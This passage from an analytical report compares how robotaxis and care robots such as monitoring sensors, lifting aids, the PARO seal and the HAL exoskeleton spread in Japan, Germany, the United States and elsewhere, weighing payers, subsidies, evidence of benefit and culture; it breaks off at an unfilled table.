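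Comparisons within countries also suggest that liability law alone does not explain where robotaxis spread. Shenzhen's rules filled a legal gap and clarified liability, as one industry figure told the South China Morning Post in 2022. But paid rides with no company staff on board began that same month in Wuhan and Chongqing, and Wuhan had no comparable local law until 2025. WeRide's first service in Abu Dhabi, with safety drivers, began before any emirate had passed a law on driverless cars. American states have broadly similar liability law, yet robotaxis operate in several Texas cities and none in New York.

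German companies mostly ask for changes unrelated to liability. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, lists harmonised approvals and an end to duplicate checks as its top demands. The German parliament's research service sees the unclear division of costs between insurers and makers as a problem for the market. But after reviewing studies and industry statements, it names the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards as the biggest obstacle, because carmakers cannot sell enough vehicles in Germany alone. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had German approval for Level 3 systems in private cars, but both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand.

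## Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care robots in Japanese nursing homes face few of the obstacles that delay robotaxis, because a home can usually buy one without asking a regulator and the robot doesn't operate around strangers on public roads. Japan also has its own robot makers, more than ten years of subsidies and a shortage of care workers. Even so, its nursing homes have bought one kind of care robot in large numbers and have rarely bought most others.

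*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites an official projection that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole. The work is physically hard, and in 2017 it paid an average of 965 yen an hour, little more than the minimum wage. In a government survey, 14% of care workers who had left their jobs gave lower back pain as a reason.

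### Sensors, lifting machines and walking aids

Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses, decides and then acts physically. In practice, official lists of care robots include devices that only send an alert. The main kinds are:

- **Monitoring sensors:** pads under the mattress or cameras that tell staff when a resident is getting up, has fallen or needs help.
- **Transfer aids:** machines that lift a resident from bed to wheelchair, or powered frames that a care worker wears to support the back.
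- **Mobility aids:** mostly motorised walking frames that residents use themselves.

Homes also buy robots for bathing, toileting and communication, including the robotic seal PARO. The latest figures come from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, which surveyed all kinds of long-term care services in autumn 2025 and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35%. The table compares the facilities in that survey where people live or stay overnight with the 857 nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied in 2017.

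| Device | Nursing homes with it, 2017 | Residential facilities with it, 2025 | Owners that had stopped using it, 2025 | Median price per device, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | 15% | 47% | 2% | 150,000 yen |
| Bathing aids | 3% | 26% | 3% | 2.7 million yen |
| Transfer aids | 8% | 16% | 19% | 474,000 yen |
| Mobility aids | about 1% | 4% | 12% | 500,000 yen |
| Communication robots | 3% | 3% | 19% | 250,000 yen |
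| Toileting aids | 0.5% | 2% | 13% | 330,000 yen |

The 2025 group also includes small group homes for people with dementia, which buy less equipment, so growth among nursing homes was probably larger than the table shows. The jump in bathing aids is doubtful. About a third of the 2025 owners had bought their first bathing aid by 2015, so the later survey probably included powered baths that the earlier one left out.

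Official headline rates are much higher than these. According to the ministry's summary, 90% of nursing homes of the main type had at least one care technology in 2025, but this includes record-keeping software and staff headsets. Nagasaki Prefecture's *令和6年度介護テクノロジー導入実態調査結果* (2025) reports a rise from 41% of facilities in 2021 to 75% in 2024, also counting software. Both rates can therefore include homes that use tablets for care records but have no lifting machines.

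### Why sensors spread more easily

A sensor costs about 1,000 dollars and works without anyone operating it. A lifting machine costs three times as much, and for every transfer a care worker has to fetch it, attach the resident and put it away. A home can also start with a few sensors and add more. Homes that owned these devices had an average of 30 sensors but only three transfer aids.

By the payback formula, a 150,000-yen sensor has to save 155 hours of work at 965 yen an hour to pay for itself. If it spares staff five minutes of checking a night, or 30 hours a year, that takes about five years. A lifting machine at the median price has to save about 490 hours, but lifting by machine is often slower than lifting by hand. The machine's main benefit is less strain on workers' backs, which the formula doesn't count.

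Even sensors mostly save work rather than money. Of the 2,705 facilities using them in 2025, 40% had replaced regular night rounds with visits based on residents' condition, 36% made fewer rounds, and a quarter had not changed their rounds. Only 3% had reduced the number of staff on duty at night. Only a third of the facilities had enough sensors to monitor every resident.

The ministry also asked facilities why they had stopped using a device. For transfer aids, toileting aids and communication robots, the most common answer was that the device had not brought the expected benefit. For sensors and mobility aids, the most common answer was that the residents who needed them had left.

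### Subsidies and care fees

The government began in 2013 by funding companies to develop robots for tasks chosen by the health and economy ministries, such as lifting. The national Robot Strategy of 2015 aimed to raise the share of people who wanted robots used in care from 60% to 80%, and to reduce the risk of back injury from lifting. The first target concerns attitudes rather than the number of robots.

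Subsidies for buyers also started in 2015, when the central government gave Japan's 47 prefectures money to improve long-term care, some of which they could spend on robots. Prefectures typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot in 2017 and up to 300,000 yen from April 2018. Nursing homes applied for the subsidies, which were first come, first served. Eggleston and colleagues count 36 prefectures with such a subsidy in fiscal 2018 and 43 by 2019. In 2016, the central government separately set aside 5.3 billion yen, up to 3 million yen per facility.

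The lower subsidy limit in force before 2018 favoured cheap devices. At 2025 median prices, a home would have received half the price of a sensor but only 21% of the price of a transfer aid. Since the limit rose, both have qualified for a subsidy of half their price.

More recently, the government has used the fees that long-term care insurance pays. Japan has had this compulsory public insurance since 2000, and it pays every nursing home according to the same fee schedule. A home therefore cannot charge more because it has bought robots, but the government can pay more to homes that use them. The revision of 2024 made three changes, according to the ministry's plan for evaluating it:

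1. Residential facilities must set up a committee on productivity, with three years to comply.
2. Facilities that use monitoring or similar technology and keep improving their work can claim a monthly supplement.
3. Some private care homes that make advanced use of technology may employ slightly fewer staff than the law normally requires.

The supplement has two levels. The lower one pays about 100 yen per resident a month and requires only one type of technology. The higher one pays about 1,000 yen but requires sensors for every resident, headsets for staff, record-keeping software and evidence of results. In August 2025, 32% of nursing homes of the main type claimed the lower supplement and 3% the higher one. Among all facilities that claimed only the lower supplement, 62% said they would find it hard to provide sensors for every resident.

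The size of the supplements explains part of this reluctance. A home with 80 residents would spend about 12 million yen on sensors at the median price. The higher supplement would bring in 960,000 yen a year, so recovering the cost from it alone would take more than 12 years. The lower supplement would bring in less than 100,000 yen a year, which barely covers the cost of the paperwork. More than a third of the facilities that claimed neither supplement thought the money wasn't worth the effort.

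Only eight homes appear in the ministry's fiscal 2024 data as using the looser staffing rule. Nursing homes must normally have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had about one for every 1.2 to 1.5. Permission to employ fewer staff is of little use to a home that already needs far more than the minimum.

### What robots did to staffing in 2017

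Nursing homes that buy robots are larger and better managed than others, so they might have more staff even without robots. To get around this problem, Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between prefectures as an instrument, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with birth rates. They divided the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017 by its number of nursing homes. This ratio ranged from 0 to 1.16 and averaged 0.21.

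The economists predicted whether a home had a robot using its prefecture's plan and the home's size, residents, management and local labour market. They then related staffing to that prediction. One more subsidised robot per home raised the probability that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points.

By that figure, the subsidies raised adoption by about 9 percentage points at the average of 0.21 planned robots per home (0.43 × 0.21). If the effect is the same at every subsidy level, about a third of the 26% of homes that had a robot would not have bought one without the subsidy.

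| Outcome | Simple comparison of homes with and without robots | With subsidies as the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% (not significant) | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6% (weakly significant) | +26% |
| Care workers with regular contracts | +3% (not significant) | −8% (not significant) |
| Care workers with non-regular contracts | +8% (not significant) | about double |
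| Managers who call staff retention a problem | −2 points (not significant) | −26 points |

All the additional staff were on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time and carry fewer benefits. The effect on retention is large, since about a third of all managers called retention a problem. Revenue did not grow significantly faster, probably because nursing homes were already almost full. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers, but the link disappeared when the economists used the instrument, so robots do not seem to have replaced or attracted foreign workers.

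The paper's main results do not include an estimate for pay. Care workers earned almost exactly the same in homes with and without robots, as did nurses. An appendix mentions lower wages for nurses in homes with robots and suggests that they may have worked fewer night shifts.

The estimated effects on staffing look too large. The paper reports differences in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small differences. The estimate for non-regular care workers is 1.06, which converts to nearly three times as many workers (e^1.06 ≈ 2.9), or more than 20 additional people in a home that started with 12. A home seems unlikely to hire that many people because it bought a few robots, most of them sensors.

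One reason the instrument gives larger effects may be how prefectures drew up their plans. Municipalities asked nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots, then passed the totals on to the prefecture. The planned number therefore partly reflects what homes already wanted, and homes that were expanding may have wanted more robots. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they controlled for other care subsidies, but neither check rules this out. Their own explanation is that homes that struggle to hire may be more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison.

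The data also include the number of workers but not their hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-time workers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total hours of care may not have changed. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, less carefully describes the method as able to "confidently isolate" the causal effects.

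### Restraints, bed sores and falls

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), also followed individual homes over time, using surveys from early 2020 and 2022. *Labour Economics* published the study in January 2025. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee*, 265 homes answered both surveys. That is about 2% of Japan's nursing homes.

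The effects on staffing are in the same direction but much smaller. The economists report in their summary for the Cato Institute that homes with 10% more robots had 0.24% more staff. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Fewer employees left as homes added robots. Growth was again strongest among non-regular staff, and ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3%.

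In the study, bed sores, which develop when people lie in one position for too long, were 26% less common, according to ITIF, and falls at night were 7% less common. Homes with more robots, especially sensors, also restrained residents less often. Some homes restrain residents, for example by tying them to a bed or wheelchair, so that they do not get up and fall while nobody is watching. Sensors that alert staff in time make this less necessary.

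Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls. The economists suggest that frail residents struggle when they use new devices to move about. Residents who walk more also have more chances to fall than those who stay in bed, so falls can rise even when residents' lives improve. Homes may also buy these robots because their residents have started to fall.

The second study has no instrumental variable, so its results are correlations. It compares each home with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as size or location, but a home that hires a good manager may buy sensors and reduce restraints in the same year. The surveys were also taken before and after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected staffing everywhere, though the economists controlled for its local severity.

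### Three robots in one nursing home

The anthropologist James Wright spent months watching staff use robots in trials at a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo, around 2017. He reached a much less favourable conclusion in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

One Japanese nursing home tried a lifting machine called Hug. Care workers stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would have spent with residents, and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. The home also tried Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, to lead afternoon exercises. Residents joined in only if a care worker stood beside the robot, copied its movements and repeated its instructions. PARO, a robotic seal, was more popular, but one resident would not eat or go to bed without it, and staff had to keep an eye on how residents handled it.

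Wright concluded that the robots did not save labour, because staff had to move, clean, start, explain and supervise them. Some of the new work also needed less skill. For example, a care worker who used to plan and lead the exercises now imitated the robot. He worried that this would make it easier to hire people with little training on poor terms.

Wright's account and the two statistical studies are compatible because they mostly cover different machines. He observed a lifting machine and two communication robots, whereas sensors were the most common robots in both studies. The ministry's survey supports his account of these devices, since nearly a fifth of the owners of transfer aids and communication robots no longer used them. The real share may be higher, because many homes return a machine after a trial and may not count themselves as owners.

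He studied only one home, and lifting machines are doing better elsewhere. Of the 126 facilities that gave details about the transfer and mobility aids they still used, 82% used them almost every day. Shiga Prefecture surveyed facilities that had received its care robot subsidy, and about 83% of the 116 that replied felt their work had become more efficient, though they had some reason to please the authority that paid them.

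Wright's findings also suggest another explanation for the increase in staff. If robots create work, a home that buys them may need more people. Eggleston and colleagues cite reviews of earlier research in which staff had to deal with technical problems, maintain the robots and help residents use them. But additional work should make staff more likely to leave, and both economic studies found that retention improved. The growth in non-regular jobs is consistent with either explanation. Sensors may make part-time night work easier, as the economists suggest, or homes may need less experienced staff, as Wright feared.

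Managers and care workers also judge the same devices differently. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 managers about care robots, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, only 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden. Almost all the evidence of care robots' usefulness comes from managers, so it probably overstates the benefits to staff.

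### Shortage, subsidy and usefulness

The shortage of care workers helps explain why the government promotes care robots, but it is a weaker explanation of which homes buy them. In 2017, about the same share of managers reported problems with retention in homes with robots (31%) as in homes without them (33%), and staff turnover was similar. Homes with robots had more residents and were more likely to have a personnel manager. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that in factories, a labor shortage raises wages until machines are worth buying. Nursing homes depend on fixed public fees and cannot pass higher costs on to residents. A shortage therefore leads to unfilled posts and tired staff as well as higher wages, and homes need robots more but have no extra money to buy them.

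Subsidies supplied some of that money. They account for perhaps a third of adoption in 2017, and in 2025 about 40% of the facilities using sensors gave a subsidy as one reason for buying them. Eggleston and colleagues could not repeat their analysis for 2018, because most prefectures had introduced subsidies by then and the differences between prefectures had become too small. It is therefore unknown how much of the later growth came from subsidies.

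Sensors probably spread faster than lifting machines after 2018 because they are cheaper and fit into the work that staff already do at night, while a lifting machine changes a task that two people can do by hand in a minute or so. Homes may also be waiting for better machines, since transfer aids have become more common despite their high rate of disuse. The labour shortage and the subsidies cannot explain the gap, because the same homes were short of the same workers and could get half the price of either device. A national fondness for robots cannot explain it either, since that should favour Pepper over a sensor pad under a mattress.

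In 2025, the ministry asked 1,292 facilities that had no care technology why, and 68% cited the purchase cost. But two thirds of the 1,292 had never applied for a subsidy, and half of those said there was no device they wanted. Many of these facilities provide care in people's own homes, where few of the devices are useful.

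## PARO and HAL: two care devices sold in several countries

PARO, a robot seal for people with dementia, and HAL, a powered exoskeleton for people with weak or paralysed legs, both come from Japan and are sold in several countries. In each country, insurers, local governments and care homes have had to decide for themselves whether to pay for them, so comparing countries can help show how much the payer matters. Comparing Japanese nursing homes with each other cannot show this, because they all receive fees from the same public insurance.

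PARO weighs 2.6 kilograms and moves its neck, flippers and eyelids in response to touch, light and sound. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at the state research institute AIST, has developed it since 1993. HAL, made by Cyberdyne, is a motorised frame of about 15 kilograms. Electrodes on the skin pick up the weak electrical signals that reach the leg muscles when a patient tries to move. Motors at the hips and knees then add force to the movement.

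### Who approved HAL and who pays for it

| | Medical approval | Who pays | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2013 (European certificate) | Accident insurers, for people injured at work | No published count |
| Japan | November 2015 | Public health insurance, for ten rare diseases | 120 devices in hospitals, March 2026 |
| United States | December 2017 (Class II) | No insurer is known to have a rate for HAL | Four clinics in southern California |

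German accident insurers paid for HAL before Japanese public insurance did. Cyberdyne's *Cybernics as human assistive technologies* (2014), a company presentation from March 2014, says the insurers covered the full price of 30,000 euros for a course of 60 sessions over three months. A Japanese government magazine confirmed in summer 2015 that German workers' compensation covered the treatment (Government of Japan, 2015). HAL became a medical device in Japan only that November, according to The Japan Times (2015), and Japanese health insurance began to pay in 2016, about two years after the German insurers.

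Most of this delay came before the Japanese regulator received an application. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified HAL for Europe in 2013, according to the EU-Japan Centre. The Japanese trial of the device ended only in August 2014, and Cyberdyne applied in Japan more than a year after it had the European certificate. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2015) dates the application to 25 March 2015 and the responsible committee's agreement to 10 November.

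The two countries' insurers also pay for different patients. German accident insurance covers people injured at work or on the way there, and HAL's German patients mostly have spinal cord injuries. Japan approved HAL for eight rare muscle and nerve diseases and later added two diseases of the spinal cord, but it still has not approved it for spinal cord injuries. Japanese workers with these injuries therefore cannot get the insured treatment that German workers could get in 2014.

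Most Germans cannot get HAL either, because statutory health insurance, which covers about nine in ten people, does not pay for it. A university hospital in Bochum applied for a hospital payment on 27 October 2015 (Cyberdyne (2015)). Three days later, the G-BA, the committee that decides what statutory insurance covers, received an application for patients in rehabilitation clinics, according to Cyberdyne's *Application to Germany’s Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) for public health insurance coverage*. More than ten years later, the G-BA has ordered a clinical trial, which German law provides for when a treatment looks promising but the evidence of its benefit is still insufficient. The trial has yet to start, though Cyberdyne's *Consolidated Financial Results (Tanshin) for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the sites have been chosen.

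This contrast within Germany is the strongest evidence that the payer matters, because the device, the certificate and the national culture are the same in both cases. An accident insurer has more incentive to fund treatment because it also pays for the injured worker's later pension and nursing. Over another 30 years of the worker's life, a 30,000-euro course pays for itself if it saves the insurer 1,000 euros a year, ignoring interest. A health insurer would pay for the same course, but much of the saving would go to the separate long-term care and pension insurance.

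Malaysia fits this pattern. Its Social Security Organization, which insures workers against injury and disability, signed a contract in December 2024 for about $4.6 million of HAL equipment over up to five years. The government had announced 65 devices, which would be about 1.9 per million residents, compared with about one per million in Japanese hospitals. The comparison is rough because the Malaysian order may include smaller models for single joints and Cyberdyne is still installing the devices.

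The United States has cleared HAL for more conditions than Japan has, including stroke, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy. Exoskeleton Report's *CYBERDYNE’s Medical HAL Obtains FDA Marketing Clearance as Class II Medical Device* (2017) covered the first clearance, and the FDA added a smaller model and more diseases in May 2024. The FDA cleared HAL, a Class II (moderate-risk) device, because it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (FDA, 2024), which is an easier standard to meet than proving a benefit in a new trial.

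Approval has brought HAL little business in the United States. According to Cyberdyne's *Consolidated Financial Result Briefing for the fiscal year ended March 31, 2026* (2026), product rentals earned 974 million yen in Japan, 451 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 38 million (about 250,000 dollars) in the Americas. Cyberdyne also earned 1,445 million yen in the Americas from treating patients at clinics it owns, but only four of those clinics offer HAL, so most of that money probably comes from ordinary physiotherapy. Since 2024, Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, has classed some exoskeletons that paralysed people take home as braces and paid for them. This rule does not cover HAL, because patients use it for a course of therapy in a clinic.

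Worldwide, 558 of the medical leg devices were in operation in March 2026, including those used in research. Cyberdyne does not publish the numbers for Germany or the United States, though it reports that foreign sales of the device grew mainly in Germany.

### How well HAL works

*Cybernic treatment with wearable cyborg Hybrid Assistive Limb (HAL) improves ambulatory function* (Nakajima, Sankai and colleagues, 2021) reports the main trial in muscle and nerve diseases. Nine Japanese hospitals enrolled 30 adults who could not walk ten metres without support. Each patient was to complete two courses of nine 40-minute walking sessions, one with HAL and a safety hoist and one with the hoist alone, in random order. This crossover design compares each patient's results under both treatments, which is useful when a disease is too rare for a large trial.

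Patients' two-minute walking distance improved by about 10 percentage points more over the course with HAL than over the course without it. They started at about 65 metres, so the difference was about six or seven metres. The result is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 19.5 points and the final analysis included only 24 of the 30 patients. Muscle strength and the number of steps per minute also improved significantly, but walking speed over ten metres and step length did not. The side effects were mild.

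Patients and therapists knew when HAL was in use, and patients who expected to walk further may have tried harder. Yoshiyuki Sankai, the second author, invented HAL and runs Cyberdyne. The trial is reasonable grounds for paying for HAL when patients have a worsening disease and no other treatment, but it provides no evidence about spinal cord injuries. For those, Cyberdyne cites a review of 27 studies in which HAL did better than nine other exoskeletons, but the G-BA wants its own trial. Stroke would be a much larger market, and Cyberdyne is preparing another Japanese trial for it after an earlier one did not lead to approval.

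### Where the robot seals went

| | Legal status | Who pays | Devices, mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Welfare device, on sale since 2005 | Mostly private buyers; subsidies for care providers | Over 2,000 |
| Denmark | In public care since 2009 | Municipalities | About 300 |
| Germany | Medical device since 2020, like the rest of the EU | Care homes; a health insurer for some home visits | No count |
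| United States | Class II medical device since 2009 | Care homes, veterans' hospitals, some federal grants | No count |

All the counts come from the seal's inventor or its maker. Shibata (2016) gives figures for Japan and Denmark that match those in The Japan Times (2013), so they may be somewhat old. In slides from late 2022, Shibata put the world total at about 7,500 seals in more than 30 countries, which is fewer than the roughly 13,000 nursing homes in Japan alone.

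Denmark decided to bring in a large number of PARO robot seals after a dementia centre in Copenhagen tested 12 of them, according to Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly*. Staff had to attend a seminar and get a licence before using one. Danish municipalities run or fund most care for older people, so a municipality that buys a seal also benefits if staff spend less time calming residents.

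With 5.6 million people, Denmark had about 54 seals per million residents. Japan had about 16, but only 30% of Japanese buyers were institutions, which leaves about 5 per million in institutional care. Relative to population, Danish care therefore used roughly ten times as many seals as Japanese care, although Japan's population is older and the seal was invented there.

More than 70% of Denmark's 98 municipalities had adopted PARO, but they had only about four seals each on average. By 2022, more than 80% had adopted it.

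In the United States, the regulator's decision came early, but it is unclear how much insurers pay. AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019) states that Medicare and private insurers reimburse therapy with PARO for patients with anxiety, pain, depression or agitation. Shibata's slides describe a doctor in Texas who received about 125 dollars for a 20-minute session. But the regulator classified PARO as a biofeedback device, and Medicare's national rule on biofeedback covers muscle retraining and certain muscle disorders and excludes psychosomatic conditions. Some therapists may well have received payment, but the rule makes general coverage for anxiety or agitation unlikely.

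The slides also mention full funding for nursing homes from the agency that runs Medicare. This is probably the project grants that the agency gives nursing homes from the fines it collects from them. These grants help individual homes but don't provide regular payments for using a seal.

Japan never approved PARO as a medical device. In 2014, national health insurance was considering whether to cover it, and three prefectures had begun to support its use (Government of Japan, 2014). Okayama, a city in western Japan, made PARO eligible under long-term care insurance, according to Shibata's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*. National coverage did not follow, and in 2022 Shibata was still preparing a trial with cancer patients to win medical approval.

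### The seal and the plush toy

The largest trial of PARO took place in Australia. Wendy Moyle, a nursing researcher, and her colleagues randomly assigned 28 care homes, with a total of 415 residents with dementia, to three groups. One group spent 15 minutes with PARO on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Another spent the same time with a PARO whose robotic functions were switched off, which the researchers called the plush toy. The third received usual care. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the robot from the effect of having something soft to hold.

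On video, residents with PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. Compared with the plush toy, PARO only made residents more engaged, meaning that they looked at it and talked to it more. The three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. A cost study of the same trial found the toy slightly better value than the robot. Some residents also wore motion sensors. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, includes a table of daytime results for 67 residents with PARO, 55 with the toy and 53 with usual care, which shows that activity fell more in the PARO group.

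Other trials are smaller or narrower. The systematic review *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents in care homes?* includes a Spanish trial of 110 residents that compared PARO with a live dog and with usual care. In an American hospital, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, compared 45 patients who spent two hours with PARO and 42 who spent the same time with a research assistant. A Japanese trial in six group homes, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), compared one session a week with three. It had no group without PARO, so it cannot show whether PARO works.

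A care home that refuses to spend several thousand dollars on PARO could therefore be making a sensible decision. Most of the benefit in the Australian trial came from a soft toy and 15 minutes of attention, which any care home can provide without a subsidy. Weak benefit probably explains much of the slow spread of both devices, but it cannot explain why Denmark bought so many more PARO seals than other countries did on the same evidence.

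### Care robots in Germany

There is no reliable count of care robots in Germany. The best recent evidence is an opinion survey, *Pflege-Monitoring ja, Roboter nein* (2026), by GKV-Spitzenverband, the association of statutory health and care insurers. Between March and May 2026, the association asked 977 managers, officials, researchers and others in long-term care about 13 digital technologies and which three they would put first. The title, which means "care monitoring yes, robots no", sums up the result. Japanese nursing homes made much the same choice when spending their own money and subsidies, so reluctance about robots may not be specific to Germany.

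German care insurance gives care homes little reason to buy. It pays a fixed monthly sum for each resident, and residents pay the rest, on average more than 3,000 euros a month in their first year. So a home that buys a lifting robot usually has to recover the cost from them. The insurance offers every provider a one-off grant of 40% of the cost of digital or technical equipment, up to 12,000 euros, but this grant also covers software for care records.

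The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, published an opinion on care robots in March 2020. It supported robots that help carers or make residents more independent. It opposed using them against the will of residents or staff, as a replacement for human relationships, or purely to save money. The opinion is not binding, and no authority has stopped a care robot because of it. If it slowed adoption, it did so only indirectly, by influencing what funders and care providers want to be seen doing.

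Trials continue, including trials of social robots that keep older people company (Euronews, *Emma und Willi*, 2026). Alexander König, a robotics professor in Munich, does not expect a major breakthrough before 2036 (ntv, *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht*, 2026). If he is right, the limits of the technology are a larger obstacle than German funding.

### The United States, China and the UAE

American long-term care has no single payer that could decide to buy robots. Medicare pays for medical treatment and for limited stays in nursing homes after a hospital visit, but not for long-term care. Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, pays for most nursing home residents at daily rates set by each state. A nursing home with robots generally receives the same rate as one without. Robots for private homes are still "mostly a pipe dream", according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an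 ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

The largest public programme is for a robot that does no physical work. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop device that reminds people to take medicine and starts conversations. In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it free to older people and planned to provide more than 800 devices. The office later reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, but the figure came from users' own answers, without a comparison group. In October 2026, UTMB, a Texas medical university, was recruiting older people for a study of ElliQ (UTMB, 2026). The New York programme started because a state agency had the budget for it, and no national insurer followed.

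China had about 320 million people aged 60 and over at the end of 2025 and may lack more than five million care workers within five years, according to *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026). In June 2025, the industry and civil affairs ministries started a pilot programme that pairs robot makers with care providers and runs to 2027. A robot for private homes has to run for at least six months in at least 200 households. This rule should produce better evidence than a demonstration in a showcase home, but no results are available yet.

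Reports from Chinese state media mostly describe individual care homes. Chen writes about a home in Wuzhen where one worker with a mobile shower system can bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two workers. Radio China International's *Hangzhou* (2026) describes another home that introduced a robotic wheelchair, an inspection robot and a companion robot in August. Neither report is enough to estimate how many Chinese homes have such machines.

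The UAE has no published count either, and care robots are probably rare there. Only a few percent of its residents are over 65, and many families employ live-in domestic workers from abroad. Cyberdyne lists approvals for HAL in Saudi Arabia and Türkiye but not in the UAE. The government brought in robotaxis early and could buy care robots just as easily, so they are likely rare because of a lack of demand.

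### Payer, age or culture?

Japan has the oldest population of these countries, but care devices have not spread fastest there in every comparison, so age structure alone does not determine the speed.

| Comparison | Older population | Who was ahead | Payer in the country that was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, first insured treatment | Japan | Germany | Accident insurers |
| HAL, devices per head | Japan | Malaysia, if the order is completed | Social insurer for workers |
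| PARO in institutions, per head | Japan | Denmark | Municipalities |

PARO is a fairer test of the age explanation than HAL, because many people who need HAL are young or middle-aged. Culture explains these results no better than age does. Denmark and Malaysia are not known for being especially fond of robots, and the same Germans who get HAL after an accident at work do not get it from their health insurer after an accident at home.

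In all three cases, the payer also bears the later costs of disability or care, so it gains if the device works. This may matter more than how generous the payment is. Japanese subsidies cover 50% to 75% of the price of a PARO seal for care providers, according to Shibata's slides. Yet communication robots remain rare in Japanese care homes, which gain little financially from using them.

Payers' decisions also depend partly on the evidence. The G-BA has held back because the evidence on HAL is thin, so part of the apparent effect of the payer is an effect of weak benefit. Use can also stay low where a payer is willing, as in Denmark, which has four seals per municipality. The payer's decision therefore explains the adoption lag of these two devices better than age or culture does, but it explains less of the intensity of use, which has remained low everywhere.

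Individuals owned about 60% of the PARO seals in Japan, and many keep them as pets. In Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands, every buyer was an institution. Private owners in Japan paid for the seals themselves, with no insurer or municipality involved, and had about 9 seals per million residents, roughly twice as many as Japanese institutions had.

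## National attitudes to robots and driverless cars

Culture is a popular explanation for the spread of automation. Its advocates argue that the Japanese welcome robots, Germans avoid uncertainty, and people in China and the Gulf trust new technology. Private buyers in Japan paid for their PARO robot seals themselves, as one would expect if the Japanese like robots.

### The case for culture

The most developed argument is that Japan's religions and fiction make people there more comfortable with robots. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) sets out this argument before testing it. Shinto, Japan's original religion, grew out of the belief that spirits can live in objects, so a machine with something like a mind is less disturbing there. Buddhism denies that even people have a fixed soul, which narrows the gap between them and machines. Judaism, Christianity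 and Islam forbid idols and leave the creation of people to God, so building a humanlike machine can seem presumptuous. Fiction follows the same pattern. Astro Boy, the robot hero of a Japanese comic that began in 1951, fights crime, while the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", rebel against humans.

Sabanovic (2010) names several researchers who trace Japanese views of robots to this history, including Frédéric Kaplan and Naho Kitano. ITIF suggests that culture "may also play a role" in how factories adopt robots. It contrasts Japan's annual Robot Award with an American debate about robots being unsafe and destroying jobs. But a government prize shows what officials want to promote and is weak evidence of public opinion.

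The argument about Germany usually relies on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for how uncomfortable people in different countries are with uncertainty. Germany scores 65, the United States 46 and China 30, which seems to fit the slow arrival of robotaxis in Germany. But if this trait held back robots, it should have held them back most in Japan, which scores 92 and has almost the same robot density as Germany.

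Edelman, a public relations company that surveys trust every year, credits the UAE's high trust to the government's long-term commitment to innovation, including the appointment of the world's first AI minister in 2017, according to Zawya's *UAE's focus on innovation results in high trust* (2024). If so, public trust is partly a product of policy, and it is hard to treat as a separate cause.

### Do the Japanese like robots more?

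*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), one of the first such comparisons, questioned Dutch, Chinese and Japanese participants and found, to the researchers' surprise, that the Japanese were the most worried about the effect of robots on society.

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 467 people from seven countries. Participants rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these fans liked robots more than the others did. They made up 60% of the Japanese and 63% of the Americans but only 38% of the Germans, so the national averages overstate how friendly Japan and the United States are to robots.

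The table leaves out the fans. The rows and columns in the paper's breakdown seem to be mislabelled, since its numbers reproduce the national averages only when read country by country with the two columns swapped. The scores below include that correction.

| Country (participants) | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealing with robots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
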